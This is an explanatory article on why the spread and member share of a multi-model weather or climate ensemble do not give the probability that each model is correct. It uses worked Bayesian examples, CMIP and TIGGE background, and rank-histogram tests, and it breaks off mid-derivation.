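# Why the spread of a multi-model forecast ensemble does not give the probability that each model is correct

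## What a multi-model ensemble is and what its spread measures

Weather, seasonal and climate forecasters often run several computer models of the same situation and compare the results. The set of forecasts is called a multi-model ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The ensemble's spread, which is how far its members differ, gives some indication of how uncertain the outcome is. It does not give the probability that any one model is correct, although people easily confuse the two.

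Suppose five weather centres use their own models to forecast the afternoon temperature in the same town two days ahead. Model A gives 26 degrees Celsius, B gives 27, C gives 28, D gives 31 and E gives 33. The town will open a cooling shelter if the temperature passes 30 degrees, and two of the five models forecast that it will. These five forecasts alone do not establish that the chance of passing 30 degrees is 40 percent, or that there is a 40 percent chance that D or E is right.

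### Physical models and their uncertainties

A physical model is a computer model that calculates a forecast from equations for physical processes, such as the motion of air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in *Framing, Context and Methods* (2021), describes the most complex climate models as "mathematical formulations of the natural laws" that govern the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Computers solve these equations on a three-dimensional grid. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, estimate that a typical recent climate model divides the atmosphere into roughly 200 by 200 by 100 cells, or four million, and tracks about ten physical quantities in each.

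Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so the model's equations cannot represent them directly. Modellers instead use an approximate formula, called a parameterization, to estimate the clouds' combined effect from the conditions in the cell as a whole. There are usually several defensible ways to write such a formula, so groups that work independently arrive at different models even where they agree on the underlying physics.

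The starting point of a forecast is uncertain too, because no network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two runs of one model from almost identical starting states can diverge strongly after a few days. A single run, even of a perfect model, may therefore fail to predict the actual weather. Forecasters run many forecasts to account for this, and can vary them in three ways.

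The oldest kind of ensemble in weather forecasting keeps one model fixed and varies its starting conditions. Centre A might run its model 50 times from slightly different winds and temperatures, and obtain afternoon temperatures from 24 to 29 degrees. Such an initial-condition ensemble samples the uncertainty about the starting state of the atmosphere. In climate work, the same technique shows how much the climate varies without external causes, which is called internal variability. All 50 runs use the same equations, however, so if the model produces too much cloud and makes summer afternoons too cool, every run will have that error.

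Palmer (2018) recalls in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* that it was clear from the start at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that varying the starting conditions would not make the ensemble reliable. The forecasters could have enlarged the initial variations until the members differed by the right amount on day seven, but the members would then have differed too much in the first days. The ensemble did not represent errors in the model itself. ECMWF therefore added a random term to the model's equations, proportional to the total effect of the parameterizations.

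Another way to represent such errors is to keep the equations and vary the constants in them. For example, a parameterization of clouds may contain a constant for how fast a rising cloud mixes with the dry air around it, and measurements may leave its value very uncertain. A perturbed-parameter ensemble samples this parameter uncertainty by running one model with many values of such constants. The climateprediction.net experiment did this with a climate model from the British Met Office. The resulting range still depends on the model's formulas, and the IPCC warns that it may well understate the true uncertainty.

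The models in a multi-model ensemble use different equations. The ensemble samples structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which processes to include, what form the parameterizations should take, and which grid and numerical method to use. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, argue that changing the constants of one model would hardly capture this uncertainty, however wide the range of values, and give this as their main reason for comparing different models.

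In practice the kinds overlap. Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations*, a guide from a Canadian climate research consortium, notes that every member of a multi-model or perturbed-parameter ensemble also contains internal variability, whose contribution these ensembles cannot isolate. The effect can be large in a small region. The IPCC shows two runs of one model under one emissions scenario whose regional temperatures for 2081–2100 differ by 1 degree for this reason alone. Part of the 5-degree difference between models A and D may likewise come from different starting conditions rather than different equations.

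### TIGGE and CMIP

Much research on multi-model ensembles draws on two large collections. One is TIGGE, originally the THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble, a shared archive of global weather forecasts from 13 centres. *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) traces it to THORPEX, a World Meteorological Organization research programme on forecasts up to two weeks ahead. A workshop at ECMWF in March 2005 settled what data the centres should contribute, and deliveries began in October 2006. THORPEX ended in 2014, but the archive continues, and its current phase runs from 2024 to 2028.

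TIGGE includes a model because a national or international centre already uses it for daily forecasts and agrees to share the output. Each centre sends an ensemble, so TIGGE is an ensemble of ensembles. The centres differ in their models, how they turn observations into a starting state, and how they represent uncertainty. Since the weather arrives within days, researchers can compare each archived forecast with what happened and build a forecast record, an archive of past forecasts paired with outcomes.

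The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) does something similar for climate. It began in the mid-1990s under the World Climate Research Programme and is now in its seventh phase. Modelling groups run the same experiments, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, with their own models and publish the results in a common format. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that CMIP results have played a central part in every IPCC report.

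Under CMIP's guidance for modellers, a group must register its institution and its model, document the model, run the required experiments with the standard input data, and publish the output. Dunne and colleagues call a small set of baseline experiments the "entry card", and accept any number of runs per experiment. The requirements include checks on the files but no minimum accuracy for the model. Modellers still test each model carefully until it produces a plausible and stable climate, which the IPCC (2007) counts as a strength of multi-model ensembles.

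The models in a multi-model ensemble are not a random sample, and nobody chose them to cover the range of possible models evenly. A group may submit one model or several versions of the same model. IPCC (2010), a report from an expert meeting, calls such collections "ensembles of opportunity", meaning that they consist of whatever models their builders chose to contribute. Many of the models share code or ancestry, so they may share errors. It is a separate question whether one may still treat the members as exchangeable, so that their labels carry no information.

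### Spread and member share

The spread of an ensemble is how much its members' forecasts differ. Forecasters measure it by the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts, or by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a forecast from the ensemble's average. In the example, the average is 29 degrees, the range is 7 degrees and the standard deviation is about 2.9 degrees. All three are calculated from the five forecasts alone.

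What the spread reflects depends on how forecasters made the ensemble. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) contrasts weather forecasts with climate projections. In a forecast from a known starting state, forecasters intend the spread to show how uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. In a long-term climate projection, it often reflects differences between models or between assumptions about future emissions. According to Williamson and colleagues, climate models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide range from 1.5 to 6 degrees. That spread measures disagreement among a few dozen groups about how to build a model, and each model is roughly its group's best guess.

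A wide spread is still some reason to expect a larger error. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) examined 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. The forecasts came from one model run from five starting states, which were taken from more than one forecasting centre. On days when the five forecasts were further apart, the error of their average tended to be larger. The correlation was weak for temperature (0.18) and stronger for air pressure (0.42). Similarly, the IPCC meeting report says the spread of climate models is "rarely a direct measure of uncertainty" but can help to characterize it.

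Member share is the fraction of members that forecast a given outcome. Two of the five members forecast a temperature above 30 degrees, so the member share for that outcome is 40 percent. Like the spread, member share summarizes the forecasts, but it looks like a probability, and climate scientists have used it as one. Tebaldi and Knutti recount that in 2001 Räisänen and Palmer computed the probability of an event as the fraction of 17 climate models that simulated it, counting each model equally. One such event was a warming of more than 1 degree at the time carbon dioxide doubles.

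### Member share, event probability and model probability

Event probability is the probability that an outcome happens, here that the temperature passes 30 degrees. The town needs this probability to decide about the shelter. Model probability is the probability, given the evidence, that a particular candidate model is the correct one. It concerns models A, B, C, D and E, and only indirectly the temperature. Member share is a count of forecasts, so it is neither of these probabilities.

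The law of total probability connects the two probabilities. Take an outcome y and candidate models M₁ to M_K, of which exactly one is correct. The probability of y is then the sum, over all the models, of the probability that y has if the model is correct, multiplied by the probability that the model is correct:

p(y) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ | data)

The vertical bar means "given". Raftery and colleagues start from this formula in their account of Bayesian model averaging, which combines forecasts by weighting each by its model's probability.

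Each factor needs information that the five forecasts do not contain. The factor p(y | Mₖ) is the forecast that model k would justify if it were the correct one. Model C's figure of 28 degrees is not enough to determine this factor, because even a correct model's forecast has some error, at least from the starting conditions. We also need to know how large that error usually is. Suppose that past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees for every model. If C is correct, the chance of more than 30 degrees is then about 16 percent, even though C's forecast is below 30.

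The factor P(Mₖ | data) comes from Bayes' rule. In words, the probability of a model after one has seen the data is proportional to the probability it had before, multiplied by the probability of the data if that model is correct. In symbols:

P(Mₖ | data) = p(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

The denominator sums over all the candidates, so their probabilities add up to one. P(Mₖ) is the prior probability, and p(data | Mₖ) is the likelihood. Suppose each of the five models has a prior probability of one fifth, and the past month's temperatures were twice as probable under D, and five times as probable under E, as under A, B or C. The products of prior and likelihood are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 2 : 5, and dividing each by their total gives the model probabilities in the table.

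| Model | Forecast (°C) | Chance of more than 30 °C if the model is correct | Model probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| B | 27 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| C | 28 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| D | 31 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.138 |
| E | 33 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.465 |

The products add up to an event probability of about 63 percent. The member share is still 40 percent, and the probability that either D or E is the correct model is 70 percent.

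Member share equals event probability in one special case, when every model has the same probability, one fifth, and a correct model makes no error. The chance of passing 30 degrees is then zero under A, B and C and one under D and E, so the sum is exactly two fifths. Anyone who reads a member share as an event probability makes both assumptions, usually without stating them. With equal model probabilities but errors of the usual size, the probability is 37 percent, which happens to be close to two fifths. If the past month had favoured A and B as strongly as it favoured E and D, the probability would be 20 percent.

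The range was 7 degrees in all of these calculations. The spread doesn't show how large each model's errors are or which model is correct, and the sum needs evidence about both. The IPCC's 2007 assessment distinguished spread from probability. It plotted bell curves fitted to its climate models' results next to published probability estimates of future warming, and said that the fitted curves "should not be regarded as PDFs" (probability distributions).

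## Why the spread does not determine the probability of a model

The spread of an ensemble and the probabilities of its models depend on different facts, so the probabilities can change while every forecast stays the same. The argument has three premises:

1. The spread depends only on what the members forecast.
2. The probability of a model depends on its prior probability and on how well the model accounts for data already observed.
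3. Two ensembles can contain the same forecasts and still differ in their models' prior probabilities and in how well those models account for the data.

Two ensembles can therefore have the same spread but different model probabilities, so the spread does not determine the probabilities.

### Support for the premises

The premise about spread is true by definition, since forecasters calculate a range or a standard deviation from the forecasts alone. The result does not depend on who built the models, which of them share code or how accurate each has been. The average and the member share are also calculated from the forecasts alone, so the argument applies to them too. In *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, Stephenson, Collins and colleagues (2012) make the general point that climate models "do not themselves produce probabilities". Obtaining a probability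 also requires a statistical model of how the simulations relate to the real climate.

The premise about model probability restates Bayes' rule, but one can accept it without accepting all of Bayesian statistics, as long as one agrees that a model's success or failure with past data affects how far we should believe it. A model's forecast can also affect how far we believe the model. If a climate model projected 15 degrees of warming by 2100, most climate scientists would suspect a mistake, because the figure conflicts with other things they know about the climate. The spread does not contain that knowledge. Without it, an outlying forecast is hard to interpret, since the outlier may be the only model that represents some important process correctly. Tebaldi and Knutti report that the IPCC's 2001 assessment discarded two models because they warmed so much, and they count this as an implicit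 reliance on agreement between models.

Climate research provides good evidence for the remaining premise. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) examined CMIP3, the third phase of CMIP, whose 23 models supplied the projections for the IPCC's 2007 report. They compared each model's error in simulating surface temperatures for 1980–1999 with the warming it projected for 2080–2099. The correlation was close to zero, so a model's projected warming indicates almost nothing about how well it reproduced the recent temperature pattern.

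### Five forecasts and two sets of probabilities

Suppose five climate models forecast warming of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.4 degrees by the end of the century. The range is 2.4 degrees, the standard deviation is about 0.97 degrees, and 40 percent of the models forecast warming above 2.5 degrees. If each forecast is treated as exact to keep the arithmetic simple, warming passes 2.5 degrees if and only if the 3.0-degree or the 4.4-degree model is correct. The probability of warming above 2.5 degrees is therefore the sum of those two models' probabilities.

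Two hypothetical ensembles, P and Q, each contain five models with these forecasts. Every model has a prior probability of one fifth. In ensemble P, the three models with low forecasts reproduce the past century's temperatures best, and the observations are six times as probable under each of them as under either of the other two. In ensemble Q, the two models with high forecasts do better. The observations are seven times as probable under the 3.0-degree model, and ten times as probable under the 4.4-degree model, as under any of the three models with low forecasts.

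| Forecast (°C) | Relative likelihood in P | Model probability in P | Relative likelihood in Q | Model probability in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 4.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |

The likelihoods add up to 20 in both ensembles, and dividing each by 20 gives the model probabilities. The probability of more than 2.5 degrees is 10 percent in ensemble P and 85 percent in ensemble Q. The 4.4-degree model has a probability of 5 percent in P and 50 percent in Q. Both ensembles contain the same five forecasts, so their spread and member share are also the same. Other likelihoods could give the event any probability between 0 and 100 percent, because there are forecasts on both sides of the threshold.

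Different priors can have the same effect. If the observations were equally probable under all five models, they would leave the priors unchanged. A scientist who started with the probabilities listed for P would still put the chance of passing 2.5 degrees at 10 percent, and a colleague who started with those listed for Q would still put it at 85 percent. Climate research comes fairly close to this case. Knutti and colleagues judge the constraints that data place on such ensembles to be "weak at best".

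The numbers in the table are model probabilities only because the example assumes that exactly one of the five models is correct. Stephenson and colleagues warn against treating the weights of real climate models as probabilities that the models are correct, because the models are not a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities.

Weights can change the results of real ensembles just as much. Tebaldi and Knutti compare unweighted shares of models with results from a weighting method by Giorgi and Mearns, using the same projections from about 20 models under a mid-range emissions scenario for both. In western North America, 38 percent of the models projected that winters would warm by more than 4 degrees by the end of the century, and weighting lowered the figure to 11 percent. For Mediterranean summers, 48 percent of the models passed the same threshold, and weighting raised the figure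 to 100 percent.

Giorgi and Mearns calculated each model's weight by multiplying two factors. The first shrinks as the model's error in simulating the region's present temperature grows, so calculating it requires observations. The second shrinks as the model's projection moves away from the weighted average of all the projections, so calculating it requires only the ensemble. Critics objected sharply to the second factor, arguing that models may agree because their builders borrowed from one another, in which case agreement is no sign of accuracy. By 2006 Giorgi was revising the method to remove the second factor.

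### Copies and missing models

Suppose two more centres join the project with the five forecasts, and each runs an unchanged copy of the 4.4-degree model under a new name. Four of the seven members now forecast more than 2.5 degrees, so the member share rises from 40 to 57 percent, and the standard deviation rises from 0.97 to 1.11 degrees, even though the copies add no information about the climate. If the two centres had copied the 2.4-degree model instead, the member share would have fallen to 29 percent and the standard deviation to 0.82 degrees.

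Copying a model does not change the probability of an event if one handles the model probabilities correctly. Three identical models are one hypothesis about the climate, so they must split its probability. In ensemble P, the three copies would split the original 5 percent, and the probability of passing 2.5 degrees would stay at 10 percent.

*The end of model democracy?* (Knutti, 2010) illustrates the problem with a host who wants to know whether it will rain on a garden party. After reading one newspaper's forecast, the host learns little from a second, because all newspapers take their forecasts from the same few weather models. Climate models are rarely exact copies of one another, but shared code causes a weaker form of the same problem in most ensembles.

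Leaving models out can distort the spread too. The groups in CMIP3 projected temperatures under three emissions scenarios, B1 (low), A1B (medium) and A2 (high). A model that responds strongly to greenhouse gases does so under every scenario, and the differences between models grow roughly in proportion to the warming, so the spread should be widest under A2. But when Knutti and colleagues plotted all the available projections for 2100, the spread was wider under B1 and A1B.

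The spread was narrower under A2 than under the two lower-emission scenarios because fewer models had been run for A2, a result of how the modeling groups had used their computing time. When Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had been run for all three scenarios, the spread under the two lower ones shrank considerably. Anyone who took the original spreads as a measure of uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that cutting emissions makes the future climate harder to predict.

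Emissions scenarios raise a similar difficulty. Researchers produce them with models of the economy and the energy system, and some models have contributed far more scenarios to the IPCC's database than others. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* proposes weighting scenarios by relevance, quality and diversity. Applied to the latest database, the weights reduce the dominance of the heavily represented models and produce different net-zero dates from those originally reported.

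### Equal weights as a prior

Supporters of member shares can reply that equal weights are the fairest choice when nobody knows which model is best. Climate scientists call this practice "one model, one vote" or "model democracy". Knutti traces the second phrase to Vladimir Kattsov, who spoke of the end of model democracy at an IPCC meeting in 2006. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the prevailing approach, despite growing evidence that equal weights are not the best.

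There are practical reasons to weight models equally. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, thinks equal weighting has no compelling foundation, but also quotes the IPCC's finding that "no universal, robust method" exists for weighting a multi-model ensemble. Knutti and colleagues warn that badly chosen weights can make scientists overconfident, which may do more harm than the information lost by weighting equally. A blog post by researchers about their own study of CMIP3, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), calls "one member one vote" a "pretty reasonable starting point". They had found that the truth lay, as far as they could tell, towards the centre of the models' spread. This finding supports equal weights, but it depends on a comparison with observations, which the spread does not contain.

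Treating five models as equally probable, at one fifth each, is a prior assumption about them, and the result is only as good as that assumption. *Comparing Methods to Constrain Future European Climate Projections Using a Consistent Framework* states that the democratic approach of weighting models equally assumes they are independent and equally plausible. Collins (2017), in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, accepts the criticism that ensembles such as CMIP's satisfy neither condition.

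Even a person with no preference among the models must decide whether to give equal weight to each model or to each centre that builds them. Suppose one centre built all three of the models that forecast less than 2.5 degrees, and two other centres built the 3.0-degree and 4.4-degree models. The probability of passing 2.5 degrees is 40 percent if each model has equal weight and 67 percent if each centre does. The forecasts give no reason to prefer either weighting.

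Assuming a uniform prior over all possible models does not help either. Knutti and colleagues point out that there is no absolute measure of distance between models, so a prior can be uniform only with respect to some chosen quantity. For example, suppose the constant for how fast a rising cloud mixes with the dry air around it is between 1 and 4 per hour. If all rates in this interval are equally probable, the chance of a rate below 2 is one third. But a modeller could instead use the mixing time, which is 1 divided by the rate and lies between a quarter of an hour and one hour. Treating all mixing times as equally probable gives a different prior for the same cloud, under which the chance of a rate below 2 is two thirds.

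Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, had to choose between counting runs and counting models. They had 51 runs from 37 models of CMIP's sixth phase, including four runs of GISS-E2-1-G. Counting each run once would have given that model 8 percent of the weight, and counting each model once would have given it less than 3 percent. They decided to count models, and their main analysis uses one randomly chosen run of each.

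One formula treats 37 climate models as equally probable at first, then weights them by comparing them with observed global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. The resulting weights were far from equal. GISS-E2-1-G received 11 percent, the most of any model, and seven models received almost nothing. These weights depend on the formula's statistical assumptions, and nine years is a short record. Still, they show that having no reason to prefer any model before seeing the data does not justify weighting the models equally afterwards.

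### Whether inclusion makes a model probable

Another defence of member shares is that modelling centres test their models for years and would not submit one they thought was wrong. So a model's inclusion in the ensemble is evidence for it, and perhaps the members deserve equal trust because they have all passed such tests.

Inclusion in the ensemble is evidence for a model, because a model that a centre has tested and submitted is more probable than an arbitrary set of equations that nobody has tested. But inclusion does not rank the models within the ensemble. Suppose that passing its centre's tests multiplies every model's likelihood by ten. In Bayes' rule, the factor of ten appears both in each model's term and in the sum in the denominator, so it cancels, and the model probabilities in ensembles P and Q do not change. Inclusion could change them only if some centres' tests were stricter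 than others', and one would then need to know how strict each centre had been.

In practice there is no common test for selecting models, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) attributes to the lack of reliable criteria on which everyone agrees. Some selection happens when centres replace old models with new ones. Knutti and colleagues observe that this amounts to giving the old models a weight of zero, and Knutti adds that it often happens without justification.

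Most modelling groups submit only their best model, and according to Knutti none of them deliberately pushes a model towards extreme behaviour. Knutti suspects that there may also be some "social anchoring", because when nobody can measure a quantity directly, groups are more comfortable with a result close to the others than one far outside their range. Such an ensemble may omit outcomes that are unlikely but possible.

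Tebaldi and Knutti report, for example, that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5 degrees in the multi-model ensembles of the time. Most studies with simpler models and perturbed-parameter ensembles, however, found a substantial probability of more than 4.5 degrees, perhaps as much as 6 or more. The member share for such values was zero despite this probability, so a share of zero may mean only that no group has yet submitted a model with that result. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) similarly concludes that the spread as a whole is too narrow because the models share defects.

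### Probabilities from weather ensembles

Weather services routinely turn counts of ensemble members into probabilities, which seems to be a counterexample. If 20 of a centre's 50 runs give an afternoon above 30 degrees, the centre may announce a 40 percent chance of it. Palmer and Räisänen (2002), in *Quantifying the risk of extreme seasonal precipitation in a changing climate*, recommended using this approach for climate, and applied it to 19 climate models to estimate the risk of extremely wet seasons.

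The weather service's 40 percent is an event probability. It cannot be the probability that a model is correct, because all 50 runs come from the same model. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, defines a predictive probability of this kind as the probability of a future observation given the models' forecasts. This definition does not refer to which model is correct.

The service needs its forecast record to justify the event probability it publishes, because the count of runs that pass 30 degrees is not enough by itself. The service can look up all the past days on which 40 percent of the runs passed 30 degrees and see how often the temperature did. If it did on 40 percent of those days, the forecasts are calibrated in this respect. If it did on only 30 percent, the service should announce 30 percent the next time 20 of the 50 runs pass the threshold.

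Climate scientists have no such record for the end of the century. Knutti points out that a weather forecaster knows the next day whether the forecast was right, but a climate projection looks decades or centuries ahead, far beyond the lifetime of the model that produced it. Researchers can still convert the spread of climate models into a probability distribution. In *Probability Distributions of CO2-induced Global Warming*, Räisänen (2005) did so with 20 models for the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles. The central 90 percent of the distribution ran from 1.0 to 2.4 degrees with a normal curve, and from 1.1 to 2.5 degrees with a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail. The choice of curve made little difference, but both curves assume that the real climate is likely to fall where the models do, and their agreement does not test that assumption.

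Even a perfectly calibrated event probability would not determine the probability of each model. Suppose a reliable method gave a 40 percent chance of more than 2.5 degrees of warming in the example with five forecasts. The probabilities of the 3.0-degree and 4.4-degree models would then have to add up to 40 percent, but the 4.4-degree model could have any probability from 0 to 40 percent. The three models with lower forecasts could divide the other 60 percent in any way.

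## When ensemble members can be treated as a random sample

The share of ensemble members that predict an event does not give the probability that any model is correct, but it may still give the probability of the event. A weather service can check this against its record of past forecasts. Where there is no record, people who read the share as the event's probability usually rely on an analogy with sampling. They treat the members as random draws from a population of possible outcomes, and the real outcome as one more draw from it.

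### Exchangeable forecasts

Forecasts are exchangeable if their labels carry no information, meaning that their joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering. If a centre runs one model 50 times from randomly varied starting states, the runs are exchangeable because their numbering is arbitrary. Exchangeable forecasts need not be independent. All 50 runs may be too cool together, as long as each run is equally likely to be too cool.

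The members of a multi-model ensemble may be exchangeable only for someone who does not know which model produced which forecast. For example, if one centre built models A and B but not C, a forecaster who has seen A's forecast can guess B's more accurately than C's.

The share of members that forecast an event can be read as the event's probability only if the real outcome is exchangeable with the members, as they are with each other. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, quote a definition from an IPCC expert meeting under which each member is "'exchangeable' with the other members and with the real system". If this holds, someone shown the five temperature forecasts and the temperature that followed, all unlabelled, could do no better than chance at picking out the real temperature.

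If this holds for the five weather models, the real temperature has a one-sixth chance of falling in each of six positions, from below all five forecasts to above them all. The forecasts were 26, 27, 28, 31 and 33 degrees. Provided these values give no reason to revise the chances, the temperature has a two-sixths chance of being above 31 degrees and a one-sixth chance of being between 28 and 31. The chance of passing 30 degrees is therefore between 33 and 50 percent, a range that includes the 40 percent share of models forecasting more than 30. With 50 exchangeable runs, 20 of them above 30 degrees, the range narrows to between 39 and 41 percent.

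Five forecasts, sorted by value, leave six places where the outcome can fall: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the four gaps between them. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the six, so it will lie outside the range of the forecasts on one day in three. With 22 members, this will happen about 9 percent of the time.

### The rank histogram

The rank histogram is the standard test of whether outcomes fall among the members as a random draw would. For each of many past cases, forecasters sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observation ranks among them. A temperature of 29 degrees would exceed three of the five forecasts and so take the fourth of the six ranks. The forecasters then plot how often each rank occurred. Over 600 days, a five-member ensemble that is exchangeable with the outcome should give about 100 days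 for each rank, so the histogram should be roughly flat.

If the members are too close together, the observation often falls outside their range and the rank histogram is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, the observation is usually near the middle and the histogram is dome-shaped. A slope suggests a bias. For example, the observation tends to have a low rank in an ensemble that is usually too warm. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined 48-hour forecasts of temperature and wind speed at 90 weather stations in the United States. The data covered 1,387 cases from 1987 to 2005, and the ensemble had ten members that differed in their starting states and some of their physics. Most of the histograms combined a U shape with a slope, although reliability varied widely between stations.

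A flat histogram does not prove that the members and the outcome are exchangeable. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) shows that an unreliable ensemble can produce one, because different faults can cancel. For example, an ensemble might be too cold in winter, too warm in summer and too widely spread in spring and autumn. The winter observations then collect at the high ranks, the summer ones at the low ranks and the rest in the middle, so the histogram for the whole year may look flat. A U shape is also ambiguous, because an ensemble with the right spread will produce one if it is too cold for half the year and too warm for the other half.

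The test also needs independent cases. Marzban and colleagues simulated 1,000 forecasts and observations from the same distribution, but made each value similar to the one before it, as successive weather values often are. One of the histograms had a pronounced slope, which would normally suggest a bias, although the simulated forecasts had none. When they repeated the simulation 20 times, the histograms as a group were consistent with a flat one.

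Independent cases are much scarcer in climate research, because there is only one present climate to compare with the models. Researchers therefore use places instead of days and find the rank of the observation in each grid cell. Neighbouring cells have similar climates, so a map with thousands of cells contains few independent comparisons. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that the CMIP3 models' maps have few effective dimensions, or independent ways of varying: about 4.6 for temperature, 7.5 for precipitation and 3.4 for air pressure at sea level. In earlier work they had considered values of 40 and 5. The same modest departure from a flat histogram would be strong evidence against exchangeability with 40 independent comparisons, but could easily be chance with five.

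### Two statistical readings of an ensemble

Climate scientists have used two different assumptions about how models relate to the real climate. Let T be the true value of some quantity, such as the climate sensitivity, and let mᵢ be the value in model i. The truth-centred reading is that each model equals the truth plus an independent error:

mᵢ = T + eᵢ

The models are then like repeated measurements of one length with an imperfect ruler. The alternative is that the models and the truth are all draws from one population with centre M:

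mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + e₀

Annan and Hargreaves call such an ensemble "statistically indistinguishable" from the truth. We call this interpretation the same-population reading. The errors have a standard deviation of σ in both cases.

Adding models reduces the uncertainty about T much more under the truth-centred reading than under the same-population reading. Under the truth-centred reading, the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the average of K independent errors, σ/√K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows. Under the same-population reading, the average of the models approaches M, but T varies around M with variance σ², which adding models does not reduce. Adding the variance of the models' average, σ²/K, gives a total variance of σ² + σ²/K, so the uncertainty about T is σ√(1 + 1/K).

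| Number of models | Uncertainty about T, truth-centred | Uncertainty about T, same-population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45σ | 1.10σ |
| 22 | 0.21σ | 1.02σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 1.00σ |

The estimated range of climate sensitivity depends heavily on which reading is used. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, calculate that the truth-centred reading of 19 CMIP3 models would give a 95 percent interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 degrees. Knutti and colleagues put the standard deviation of the CMIP3 sensitivities at 0.69 degrees, which gives an interval of about 3.2 ± 1.5 degrees for the same models under the same-population reading.

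One can also get intervals by counting models, without assuming a bell curve. If each model is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the directions of their errors are like coin tosses, and the truth is very probably near the middle of the models. If the truth is instead a twentieth draw from the same population as 19 models, it is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, and the models' full range has an 18 in 20 chance of containing it. Annan's blog post about the CMIP3 study, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, gives the 90 percent intervals as 2.7 to 3.4 degrees for the truth-centred reading and 2.1 to 4.4 degrees for the other.

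Annan calls the narrower interval absurd and argues that the assumption behind it is implausible. Modellers do not know the true climate, so they cannot build models that scatter evenly around it. If they could, they would be able to predict the climate almost perfectly by building more models and taking the average, without any new theory or observations.

Even so, many published methods have relied on the truth-centred reading. Knutti and colleagues list about ten papers whose Bayesian methods assume independent models, including some by members of their own team. In one of these methods, the probability distribution for global warming by 2080–2099 narrows as the number of models rises from 4 to 10 to 21. Knutti and colleagues describe the choice of reading as a somewhat philosophical question about which quantity one wants to estimate. These methods estimate the central tendency that the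 models share, and adding models makes that estimate more precise. It is a mistake to treat the narrow distribution for that tendency as the uncertainty about the real climate.

The same-population reading is more plausible given how models are built. Modellers make many choices that reflect what they believe about the climate, so the ensemble centres on their average belief. If their disagreement is about as large as their errors, the truth will lie about as far from the centre as a typical model does. Annan and Hargreaves tested this with rank histograms of surface temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure. The histograms were close to flat, with a slight dome, so the models' spread was if anything too wide.

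Those histograms describe the present climate, to which modelling groups tune their models. Tuning pulls the models towards the observations, which may help keep the observations near the middle of the ensemble. Groups cannot tune their models to the climate of 2100, so Hargreaves (2011) tested an ensemble on the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the climate was much colder. Annan and Hargreaves count this as further support for the same-population reading in their 2011 slides, but Hargreaves acknowledges that the ensemble had too few models for a statistically significant result.

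Which reading is appropriate can also depend on the quantity. In their review *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) contrast long-term averages with year-by-year temperatures. A perfect model should reproduce a long-term average, so it is reasonable to want the errors of independent models to be unrelated and to cancel. But it could not reproduce the observed sequence of warm and cool years, because much of that sequence is due to chance. The observed sequence is then one of many possible sequences, as in the same-population reading. Abramowitz and colleagues add that the meaning of the spread is less clear when Annan and Hargreaves apply this reading to long-term averages, because the spread then has to represent the modellers' imperfect knowledge instead of chance variation in the climate.

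### How shared errors limit the average

Both readings treat the models as independent draws, but real models share some of their errors. The effect on the average is easy to derive. Split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part dᵢ of its own:

eᵢ = c + dᵢ

Let σ² be the variance of a single model's error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two models. The shared part then has variance ρσ², and each model's own part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging K models leaves c unchanged, because every model contains it, and divides the variance of the other part by K. The error of the average is therefore

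σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

As K grows, this falls towards σ√ρ and not towards zero. One can express the loss as an effective number of models, which is the number of independent models whose average would have the same error:

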